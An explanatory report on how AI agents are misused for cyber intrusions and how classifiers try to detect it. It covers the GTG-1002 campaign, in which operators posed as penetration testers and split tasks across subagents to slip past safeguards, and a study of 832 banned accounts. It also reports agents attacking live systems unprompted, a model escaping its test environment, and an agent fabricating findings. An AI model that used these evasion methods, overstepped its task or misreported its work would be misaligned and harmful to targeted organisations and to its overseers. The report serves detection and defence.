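# How AI agents are misused for cyberattacks and weapons development, and how classifiers try to detect it

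## AI agents, their tool calls, and the classifiers that read them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools over many steps. It runs a command, takes in the result and chooses the next command, sometimes for hours. Programmers use agents to write and test software, and security teams use them to look for security flaws in their own networks. Other people have used them to break into networks, write malware, develop guidance software for missiles and plan research on dangerous pathogens. The companies that run the models try to detect this misuse with classifiers, which score a request, a reply or a whole session for prohibited use. A high score triggers a block, a flag or a review.

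Misuse is hard to detect mostly because much of the work is dual use, meaning the same actions can serve attack or defence, weapons or medicine. In a penetration test, a specialist attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and the commands can be identical to a criminal's. The classifier receives those commands but seldom the contract showing that the owner agreed to the test. Much of the public evidence on how well classifiers work also comes from the firms that build them, above all Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models. It is therefore important to note whether anyone outside those firms has checked each claim.

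### What an agent leaves behind

A tool call is one action that an agent takes outside its own text, such as running a command or loading a web page. In an invented example, the owner of a small bakery asks an agent why her website loads slowly. The model writes that large photographs are a common cause, then calls a tool that lists the files in the site's image folder. The result shows forty photographs, three of them very large. A second tool call shrinks those three, and the result confirms the change. A third loads the home page and measures a load time of just over one second, down from nine. The agent reports this to the owner and stops.

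The session's trace is an ordered record of nine entries: the prompt, the model's opening text, three tool calls, three results and the closing reply. An investigator learns more from the calls and results than from the prompt, because a user can describe a job falsely, but the commands still have to run on a real machine. Even the full trace doesn't prove that the woman owns the bakery.

A language model by itself only produces text. Other code, called scaffolding, turns that text into actions, feeds the results back to the model and keeps notes between steps. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic study of misuse, describes scaffolding as the code, architecture and tooling around a model that make it more capable. Scaffolding can also start subagents, which are agents that each do part of the job. A subagent often has its own trace, and a reviewer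 who reads only that trace may see a routine task with no sign of the larger purpose. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, argues that testing a model in isolation understates the risk, because the risk depends on the combination of the model, its scaffolding, its tools and its degree of autonomy.

Developers used to write a separate connection for every tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaces those connections with one open standard. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes how a developer puts a tool or data source behind an MCP server, and an AI application, the client, connects to it. The tool could be a calendar or a network scanner. Guru and colleagues report that the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used MCP to connect ordinary open-source penetration-testing tools.

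### Misuse and overreach

In that campaign, people set the aim and used the agent to carry it out, so it was misuse. Agents have also attacked systems that nobody told them to attack. This happened in July 2026 in the laboratory of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI's account of the events. In 122 attempts at two cyber challenges, AISI found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, against what were in practice real people and organisations. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

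Booz Allen treats the 2025 campaign as part of the same rising trend as the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which a model escaped its test environment and broke into another company's network. That is reasonable as a statement about capability, but the two cases differ in ways that matter for detection. A misuser has a harmful aim, which may be disguised, and the developer can refuse the request or close the account. When an agent exceeds its instructions, the user may have done nothing wrong, and banning them doesn't help. The remedies are better isolation, better training and monitoring the agent itself. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, calls the first problem misuse and the second misalignment. Classifiers that screen for cyberattacks and weapons development mainly address misuse, though the agent's tool calls can look identical in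 both cases.

### The stages of an intrusion

Break-ins follow a rough sequence, which Booz Allen divides into seven stages. The attacker first gathers information about the target (reconnaissance), then breaks into a machine (initial access) and secures lasting access to it (foothold). The attacker next obtains passwords or other credentials and gains higher privileges on the system, then uses these to move to other machines in the same network (lateral movement). Finally, the attacker reaches the objective, typically control of the whole domain. Real attackers return to the middle stages many times.

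Analysts describe the detail with ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE. It lists attackers' goals, called tactics, and the techniques used to achieve them, each with an identifying number. The edition that Guru and colleagues used has 14 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact. Technique T1087, for instance, is account discovery, which means finding out which user accounts exist on a system. Intruders do this, and so do administrators preparing to close the accounts of people who have left. The catalogue gives everyone the same names for actions but doesn't cover whether the person taking them had permission. It also has no entry yet for an agent that chains techniques together without a person, which Guru and colleagues regard as the distinguishing feature of the most dangerous cases.

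### How far agents get on their own

Until 2026, it was reasonable to doubt that models could carry out a whole intrusion rather than just help with single stages. AISI built a simulated network called The Last Ones to test this. It has about 20 machines in four subnets, and the attack takes 32 steps from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It finds that each tenfold increase in the computing budget produced roughly the same gain in progress, with no sign of a plateau.

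The first model to finish all 32 steps was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, in April 2026. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. By the summer, the leading closed models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two finished in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. In the same test, Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to release the weights for anyone to download, averaged 17 steps and finished in 1 of 10 attempts.

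These measurements come from a government, so they do not depend on a developer's claims. But the range is an easy target. It has no defenders or defensive software, agents are not penalized for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately included a route to the goal. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an independent set of ranges, reported more modest results in June. Models completed a fair share of realistic tasks, but their results varied widely from run to run. They also struggled with long chains of steps after the first break-in and left warning signs when defences were active.

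AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, answers part of that objection because it has stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for the newer Astra and 11 of 11 for the older, with one further run cut short by an infrastructure fault. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no security team was responding, some standard Windows protections were off, the network was small and had no cloud services, and a misconfigured router let the agents start closer to the goal than AISI had meant. The deputy technology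 chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks unaided. His conclusion seems about right on this evidence, since he did not claim that the models could evade a capable security team.

AISI ran the OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled, so the results measure what an attacker could do without them. Classifiers are a large part of the safeguards on a model that runs only on its developer's servers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model. Developers lose that control when they release the weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model without these protections. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7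 months. On that estimate, classifiers on a hosted model give defenders a few months to prepare before open models catch up.

### Three ways to build a classifier

The first safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a refusal. GPT-6 Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve, and classifiers are meant to catch the requests that the model doesn't refuse.

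The simplest kind of classifier is a prompted model. A developer gives a general language model a written policy and part of a trace, and prompts it to classify that part as allowed or prohibited. The developer can change the policy by editing the text, but a second large model has to process everything the first one does. A fine-tuned model takes more work to prepare, because the developer trains it further on examples that people or other models have labelled as allowed or prohibited. It can then be smaller, quicker and more consistent, but a new policy requires new examples and more training. Anthropic uses both kinds, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), and runs several classifiers at once, each designed to detect one type of harm. They have to process trillions of tokens without using too much computing power or interfering with harmless work.

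A linear probe does without a second language model. While the main model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers at each of its layers, and such a list is an activation vector, *h*. The probe turns it into a score:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *w* is a list of weights as long as *h*, and *b* is a constant that shifts the result. The dot means that the probe multiplies *w* and *h* entry by entry and adds up the products. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *h* is (2, −1, 3), *w* is (0.5, 1, 0.4) and *b* is −0.7. The score is 1 − 1 + 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. If the developer has set the alarm threshold at zero, this score triggers the alarm.

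To find *w* and *b*, the developer runs the model over many texts with known labels, saves the activation vectors, and fits the weights so that prohibited texts score high and permitted ones low. A real vector has thousands of entries, so the probe needs thousands of multiplications per token, far fewer than the model already performs. A probe learns whatever differences separate the two groups of training texts, so if the prohibited ones were full of security jargon, it may end up detecting jargon. A reviewer also can't tell from the score alone why a text was flagged. And because the probe produces one score per token, a long trace yields many scores that have to be combined into one judgement. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic has extended its probes to signs of high-risk attackers, without publishing how well the probes work.

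Developers often combine two classifiers in a cascade. The first uses little compute and screens everything, passing only what looks suspicious to the second, which uses more.

### From one request to a whole account

A classifier can evaluate a request alone, before the model answers. It can also evaluate the whole exchange, both request and reply, which helps when a harmless-looking question gets a dangerous answer. Other options are to evaluate the full trace of a session or everything a user's account has done over weeks.

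Some requests are recognisably harmful on their own. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic blocks individual requests for ransomware development and mass data theft on its most capable models. Users can defeat that approach by task splitting, which means dividing a harmful project into requests that look harmless unless they are read together. To detect this, Anthropic has a model summarise individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together for concerns about the account. OpenAI says that its monitoring for high-risk users now takes in a wider context, and that its model refuses a broader range of cyber help for accounts OpenAI rates as higher risk. However, if a classifier waits to judge a whole session, every tool call in it will already have run.

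Responses differ in how much they hurt a user who did nothing wrong. A flag queues the case for review while the work continues. Rerouting sends the request to a weaker model, which may still be good enough for a legitimate task. A block stops the reply, and a ban closes the account. Anthropic also describes a milder step, adding instructions to the model's prompt mid-conversation to steer its answer away from, for example, spam or malware. A developer can tolerate a much higher error rate for flags than for bans.

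### Why most alarms are false

Take invented numbers. An AI company handles 1,000,000 agent sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier has a recall of 95%, meaning that it catches 95 of every 100 malicious sessions, and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, meaning that it wrongly flags 5 of every 1,000 legitimate ones. Both figures sound excellent. The classifier raises 95 true alarms. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 legitimate sessions, which makes about 5,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

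95 ÷ (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

or about one in 54. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect: when the thing sought is rare, even a small error rate on the huge innocent majority swamps the true finds.

Better recall barely raises the share of alarms that are real. A classifier that caught all 100 malicious sessions would be right in only 2% of its alarms. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.05%, leaves about 500 false alarms and raises the share of real ones to 16%. A cascade can raise it further. Suppose a second classifier, which uses more compute, examines the 5,095 alarms, keeps 90% of the real ones and wrongly keeps 2% of the false ones. About 86 real and 100 false alarms remain, so nearly half are real, but the cascade misses about ten more malicious sessions than the first classifier alone.

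Banning an account after three alarms would remove penetration testers along with attackers, because false alarms do not strike honest users at random. A penetration tester's sessions may trip a cyber classifier every working day, while a baker's will almost never trip it. If false alarms were random, the chance that three given sessions of an honest user would all trip the classifier would be 0.5% cubed, or one in eight million, and a company could confidently ban on the third alarm.

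## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group of accounts that were using Claude Code to break into other organisations' networks. Over the next ten days, it investigated how far the operation reached, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state.

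The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* reports four. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as scanning networks, breaking into them and copying data. Almost everything publicly known about the case comes from Anthropic, and several security researchers have doubted parts of its account.

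### The framework around the agent

People first had to build a framework around Claude Code. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that this was the hardest part and took the most human labour. Once it was built, an operator entered a target and clicked a button.

Claude then acted as an orchestrator, dividing the attack into small technical jobs and giving them to subagents. One subagent might scan for weaknesses while another checked whether a password worked. Ordinary code tracked each attack's progress, moved it from one phase to the next and collected results from many sessions. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source ones, so a classifier looking for unusual malware would have found very little. The group itself contributed the code that connected the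 tools and put the jobs in order.

### The six phases

People did most of the work in the first phase, which was choosing targets. An operator entered a target's name, and the framework set the agent to work on several targets in parallel. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. These sessions were hard to distinguish from legitimate work because they contained few tool calls, and a real firm with several clients could start the same way. The list of targets was a better clue, because few firms would have permission to test technology companies, banks and government agencies in several countries at the same time.

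During reconnaissance, the agent used an automated browser and other tools to list each target's systems, study how their logins worked and look for possible weaknesses. Security teams regularly do this to their own networks, since they can't protect machines they don't know about. In one of the successful intrusions, though, the agent's later tool calls reached information that only insiders should see. It found services inside the network, mapped the whole network and identified valuable systems such as databases.

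Next, the agent tested the weaknesses it had found. In Anthropic's example, it identified a flaw in a server, read about ways to exploit it, wrote the exploit code and confirmed that it would work. It then wrote a report and waited for a person to approve the attack. All of this is standard in a penetration test. After approval, the agent used the flaw to get into the network and began listing internal services and administrators' login pages. Many authorised tests go this far too, so someone who saw only these steps could tell that the intrusion was real but not whether the network's owner had agreed to it.

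The fourth phase was collecting credentials and moving to other machines. The agent queried internal services, extracted certificates from configuration files and tried the credentials it found on databases, logging systems and other parts of the network. It worked out on its own which credentials opened which systems and how much access each one gave. People reviewed the harvested credentials and approved access to the most sensitive systems. Administrators also search configuration files for forgotten passwords to remove, and a single login attempt is ordinary. The connection between the calls revealed the misuse, because the agent took credentials from one system and used them to enter others.

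The agent worked most independently while collecting data. In one example, it logged in to a database with a stolen credential, studied how the database was organised, copied account details and created a new account so that the group could return. It then downloaded the query results, sorted them by sensitivity and intelligence value, and wrote a summary. An analyst might run similar queries and summarise the results for her own employer. But a penetration tester usually needs only a small sample to prove that data was exposed, so copying data in bulk and ranking it by intelligence value is hard to explain as a test.

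Anthropic counts documentation as the sixth phase, although the agent kept notes throughout on the services, credentials and data it had found and how far each attack had progressed. Penetration testers also document their work, so that clients know what to fix. GTG-1002 used the notes to resume after interruptions and to pass work between operators. Anthropic also found evidence that the group passed its continuing access on to other teams after meeting its first intelligence goals.

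MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, the campaign's entry in the ATT&CK catalogue, shows that many of the individual actions were ordinary. Six of the listed techniques are forms of discovery, such as finding accounts, files or network settings, and an administrator might use all six in a normal week. One of them, account discovery (T1087), covers the agent's search for highly privileged accounts.

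### Agent hours and human minutes

Anthropic compares the agent's time with the operator's for two stretches of work. The agent worked for 1–4 hours on the steps from scanning a target to exploring the inside of its network, while the operator spent 2–10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the exploit. In the database example, the agent worked for 2–6 hours, and the operator spent 5–20 minutes reading the results and approving what to take out of the network. Anthropic's shorter public summary estimates that each hacking campaign needed perhaps four to six critical human decisions.

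The operator supplied about 3–5% of the combined time if we compare the low ends of these ranges with each other, and then the high ends. Anthropic's overall figure for human effort is higher, at 10–20%, but it doesn't say what it counted, only that it derived the split from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. If Anthropic counted requests, an agent that retried a failed scan a thousand times would have raised its share without achieving anything more. The timings also leave out the work of building the framework. The 80–90% figure roughly describes who operated the tools during an attack, but it is weak evidence of how much human skill the agent replaced.

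### Signals in content and in behaviour

The two clearest signals in the content of the sessions were that the agent tested harvested credentials across many systems and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. A classifier needs context to recognise either. A login attempt looks suspicious only if the classifier can tell that the agent took the password from another machine earlier, and a subagent's trace might contain the login but not the theft. Sorting documents by importance also looks harmless unless the classifier has evidence of whose documents they are.

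Other signals were in behaviour, which a monitoring system can measure without interpreting the text. The most striking was speed. Anthropic first claimed thousands of requests per second in its summary, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. Even the lower rate is too fast for a person typing, but a legitimate coding agent with several subagents can also reach it.

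The agent also worked on several targets in parallel and kept a separate record for each. It took in large amounts of data and wrote little text, which Anthropic interprets as evidence that it was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a person. An agent looking for errors in a company's server logs would also read a lot and write little. The agent resumed work over several days without anyone reconstructing what it had done, as agents on long programming projects also do.

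Together, these behavioural signals show a machine doing sustained work on a lot of data, which many customers want from an agent, so a classifier that relied on them alone would flag many honest users. The signals are more useful when the classifier also considers content, because few honest projects combine rapid activity against unrelated organisations with passwords taken from one system and tried on another.

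Klein told VentureBeat that each query looked legitimate on its own and that the pattern emerged "only in aggregate". VentureBeat also describes the queries as five to ten words long, unlike a person's normal browsing. That detail may be unreliable, because the article attributes figures to Anthropic's report that aren't in it, including a comparison with teams of 10–15 skilled operators.

### Why the false identity worked for a time

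The operators' claim to be security professionals worked because it explained almost everything they asked for. Penetration testers routinely ask for network scans, and Claude had no way to contact the supposed client. The framework also kept the larger purpose out of the subagents' prompts, so each subagent received a small technical job with a plausible explanation. A model that refused everyone who claimed to be a security professional would also refuse the many people who are telling the truth.

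The group had to get past Anthropic's monitoring as well as the model's training. IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reports that Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told two House subcommittees in December 2025 how the group did this. He said it used sophisticated network infrastructure to get around the company's safeguards and detection, then deceived the model about the purpose of the tasks.

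Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* adds that Anthropic's monitoring flagged unusual patterns suggesting automated chains of tasks. It is plausible that the attack's duration helped expose it, because the cover story could explain almost any single action but was a poor explanation for the targets, stolen credentials and copied data that accumulated each day.

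However, the group had broken into several organisations before Anthropic finished shutting it out. Anthropic doesn't say which classifier flagged the activity or how long the group had been active before then, so recall can't be estimated from this case. After the investigation, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

### What the agent's invented findings imply

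The agent frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported obtaining credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

Errors like these matter because each step of an intrusion depends on the ones before it. If an agent got each of five steps right 80% of the time (invented numbers), the whole chain would succeed only about a third of the time without any checks (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An agent can discover some errors itself, such as a false password, which fails when the agent tries it. It is less likely to notice that a supposedly secret document was already public.

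Klein told CyberScoop that after the agent listed the assets connected to a target, a person reviewed the list before the agent moved on to penetration testing. CyberScoop found at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checked the output or sent the agent back to work. Klein estimated that the operation would have needed a team of about ten without the agent, but he said it wasn't fully automatic because it still needed a human operator.

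The academics who spoke to Live Science disagreed about how much this level of autonomy mattered. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called the operation "a hybrid model" and doubted the 90% figure. She thought existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the account was probably overstated, but he found several details believable, including the invented findings and the small number of successful intrusions. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considered the attacks trivial but thought the important development was how much of the orchestration the AI did.

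The House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called the operation "partially autonomous". That fits the evidence better than Anthropic's description of an attack "largely executed without human intervention". The agent worked alone for hours within a phase, but people decided whether it could take the most consequential steps. This limit applied to the models of 2025, before Mythos Preview finished AISI's undefended test range on its own.

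### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Most critics objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. Threat reports normally include these technical traces, such as domain names, internet addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files, which other organisations can search for on their own networks. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont said on LinkedIn that the report contained no actionable intelligence, and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and defenders could already detect them.

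In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a security specialist who uses the name djnn says Anthropic also didn't name the tools, explain what kind of information the group had stolen or tell defenders how to recognise an AI agent in their networks. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender makes a similar complaint in the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*, saying that Anthropic made bold claims without verifiable evidence.

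Jen Easterly, a former director of the American cyber defence agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks. But she said outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had to intervene or where the model had made things up. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. Her request is more useful here than the demand for file fingerprints, because the group used common tools whose fingerprints would also match copies on legitimate testers' computers. Internet addresses would still have helped, and prompts and failures would have let researchers examine the claims about autonomy.

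Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and other organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it, but hadn't wanted to give them to the general public. This reasonably answers the charge that nobody could act on the findings, but nobody outside those agreements can check them.

The Stack contrasts Anthropic's approach with that of Volexity, a security firm that a month earlier had reported on a different group with suspected links to China. Volexity published indicators and cited the group's pace, the variety of its campaigns and some nonsensical decisions as reasons to think it used language models. The firm acknowledged that no single piece of evidence could prove this. Volexity's findings make it more believable that such groups were using AI at the time, but they don't corroborate the GTG-1002 case.

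The attribution to China is also unconfirmed. Klein said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours alone are weak evidence, and Klein said that he couldn't disclose everything. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reported that independent agencies hadn't confirmed the attribution and that a Chinese embassy spokesperson had dismissed it as "unfounded speculation".

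Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose a closely monitored American model when it could build its own. She suggested the hackers wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message. Her explanation is speculation, and the group may just have wanted the best coding agent it could get.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten governments into regulating open-source models out of existence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, since it argues that defenders need AI too. That is a good reason to want outside checks, but it isn't evidence that the campaign didn't happen. Anthropic also disclosed two unflattering facts, that hackers had got past its safeguards and that its agent had invented results.

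Official attention has added little independent evidence. Every technique in MITRE's entry cites Anthropic's report, and Graham's testimony to Congress also came from Anthropic. The account is detailed and consistent with what agents could do at the time, so somebody probably did use Claude Code for a serious intrusion campaign. The 80–90% figure and the attribution to China are less certain.

Similar doubts surrounded Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Ámbito's *Anthropic asegura haber detectado intentos de usar su inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes a debate over whether Anthropic's warnings were real or a marketing strategy for competing with OpenAI. This criticism was more about the company's motives than about missing technical evidence in particular cases. Anthropic says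 it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, much as Klein had said in 2025. It also says it chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, so the cases don't show how common such misuse is, even if all of them are accurate.

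## What 832 banned accounts asked for

One unusual group ran the espionage campaign, so it can't show what attackers typically want from an agent. Guru and colleagues studied a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched what the users had asked Claude to do with techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue. The results show which requests were common among these users and which were associated with the accounts that worried Anthropic most. Classifier designers also need to know how often honest users make the same requests, which the results don't show.

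### From account histories to 13,873 observations

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team. It banned other accounts during the year, but the researchers kept only those with enough detail to identify the techniques used. An account banned after a single suspicious request would probably not have had enough, so the sample probably leans towards longer and more varied misuse.

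For each account, the researchers summarised the activity, identified the techniques in the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics and 482 techniques, including the narrower variants that MITRE calls sub-techniques.

Accounts averaged 16.7 observations each, and the median account used 16 different techniques, so an observation apparently records that an account used a technique, regardless of how often. If so, the data don't distinguish someone who tried one stolen password from someone who tried ten thousand. They also leave out the order of the actions, which was one of the clearest signs of misuse in the espionage campaign.

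The American telecoms company Verizon worked with Anthropic on some of this data for part of its 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*. The blogger jcmunera writes that Verizon's version covered 793 threat actors, and that Anthropic had already taken action against all of them. The collaboration therefore couldn't reveal which attackers Anthropic had missed.

### Common requests and rare ones

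Most of the accounts asked for help preparing an attack. The table shows the share of accounts that used Claude for each technique or stage, alongside a legitimate job that can look similar. The figures come from Guru and colleagues.

| Technique or stage | Share of the 832 accounts | Similar legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% | Writing samples to test antivirus software |
| Disguising code or files (obfuscation) | 64.7% | Protecting commercial software from copying |
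| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% | Backing up files |
| Impairing defences | 54.9% | Turning off a security tool that blocks an update |
| Injecting code into another running program | 30.3% | Debugging software |
| Privilege escalation and impact | 22.5% | Checking in a penetration test how far a flaw leads |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% | Maintaining many machines over a network |

Defence evasion, which covers hiding from or disabling security tools, appeared in 84.4% of the accounts. Lateral movement made up only 0.7% of all observations, and fewer than 12 accounts used Claude with the usual services for remotely logging in to other machines.

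The eventual victim can't see most of the preparation. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues point out in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection* (2026) that attackers write and disguise malware on their own machines, where it leaves nothing in the target's logs. They were writing for Vectra AI, which sells network monitoring, so they have a commercial interest in their advice to watch for intruders inside the network. But they are right about malware, so the model's developer may be the only outsider with a chance of noticing this work. They go too far when they say that the collection of local data also happens on the attackers' machines, since Guru and colleagues describe it as harvesting data from compromised systems.

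Lateral movement may be rare in the data because attackers already have good tools for it, or because Claude refuses more of those requests. Anthropic's safeguards may also detect malware more easily than an ordinary login, in which case malware writers would be overrepresented in the sample. The study can't separate these explanations because it includes only accounts that Anthropic caught. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that sophisticated attackers may use open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. The firm concludes that the data probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing.

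### How ARiES scores an account

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which they call the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). It has three parts:

ARiES = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30)

The threat part covers how clear the user's harmful intent is, how skilled they are, how they try to avoid detection and what other intelligence Anthropic has about them. Claude grades the user's skill from their prompts and tool calls. The vulnerability part covers how much the model could contribute to the harm and how risky the interface is. Coding agents and APIs (the connections through which other programs use the model) get the most points because they let a user automate an attack. The impact part combines the scores of Anthropic's safety classifiers with investigators' judgement of the actual or possible consequences.

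Security teams traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact to estimate risk. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack fails if any of the three is missing. But a single zero makes the whole product zero, and Guru and colleagues give two examples where that would hide something important. In one, an inexperienced user with no harmful intent is experimenting with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. In the other, someone with openly malicious aims uses Claude to develop working malware, but Anthropic has no evidence yet that they have deployed it.

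In an invented example, the accidental case scores 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact, while the malware author scores 30, 30 and 0. Multiplying the scores gives zero for both, but adding them gives 50 and 60, so a reviewer would look at both.

A drawback of adding the three parts is that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Very different people can also get similar totals. A conversation might be enough for the accidental user, while the malware author should lose the account, so a reviewer needs to see the three parts as well as the total.

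### What set the high-risk accounts apart

The most common requests were poor indicators of risk. The highest- and lowest-scoring accounts used defence evasion at about the same rate, and the same was true of resource development, the tactic that includes writing malware. A classifier for malware development might catch many of these users, but it wouldn't help investigators decide which of them to examine first.

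Hands-on work inside a network was a better guide to risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and Guru and colleagues found no stronger marker. Several related techniques were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole sample. These included logging in remotely, using valid accounts, extracting stored passwords from an operating system, packing collected data into archives, and using web shells, which are hidden programs that let an attacker control a web server.

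These differences are limited evidence. Ten points on a scale of 100 is a modest gap, and the result for remote logins rests on a few accounts. The comparison is also partly circular, because someone moving through a victim's network is likely to get more points for impact than someone who has only written a script. The score would tend to be higher even if lateral movement indicated nothing else about the user.

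When they examined technical skill, Guru and colleagues avoided circularity by removing the skill grade from the score before comparing it with the rest. The correlation was r = 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Skill therefore accounts for only about 8% (r squared) of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques predicted the score about as weakly, with r = 0.27.

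Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter companion to the study, suggests why. The least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, because the model can do highly technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves. However, the sample included only banned accounts, so skill and variety of techniques could still help distinguish attackers from ordinary customers, even if they barely help to rank attackers.

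About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, but levels of risk were statistically indistinguishable among people who used only the chat interface, only the API or only coding agents. This is odd because ARiES gives more points for using coding agents and APIs. Either the interface adds very little to the total score, or chat users scored more points on other factors.

GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's score to the scaffolding that let its agent chain techniques with little human help. Their explanation is convincing for this case, but the study doesn't report measuring scaffolding across the sample, so it doesn't show how well scaffolding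 would separate dangerous accounts from the rest.

### Why the scores rose during the year

The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second. The requests also shifted towards work inside a victim's network, though Guru and colleagues call the shift subtle. Account discovery rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves.

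They interpret the figures as a move from preparing attacks to carrying them out, including by people with little skill. They also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. This is quite likely, because the second half of the study began at about the time of the GTG-1002 investigation, after which Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and so may have become better at finding live intrusions.

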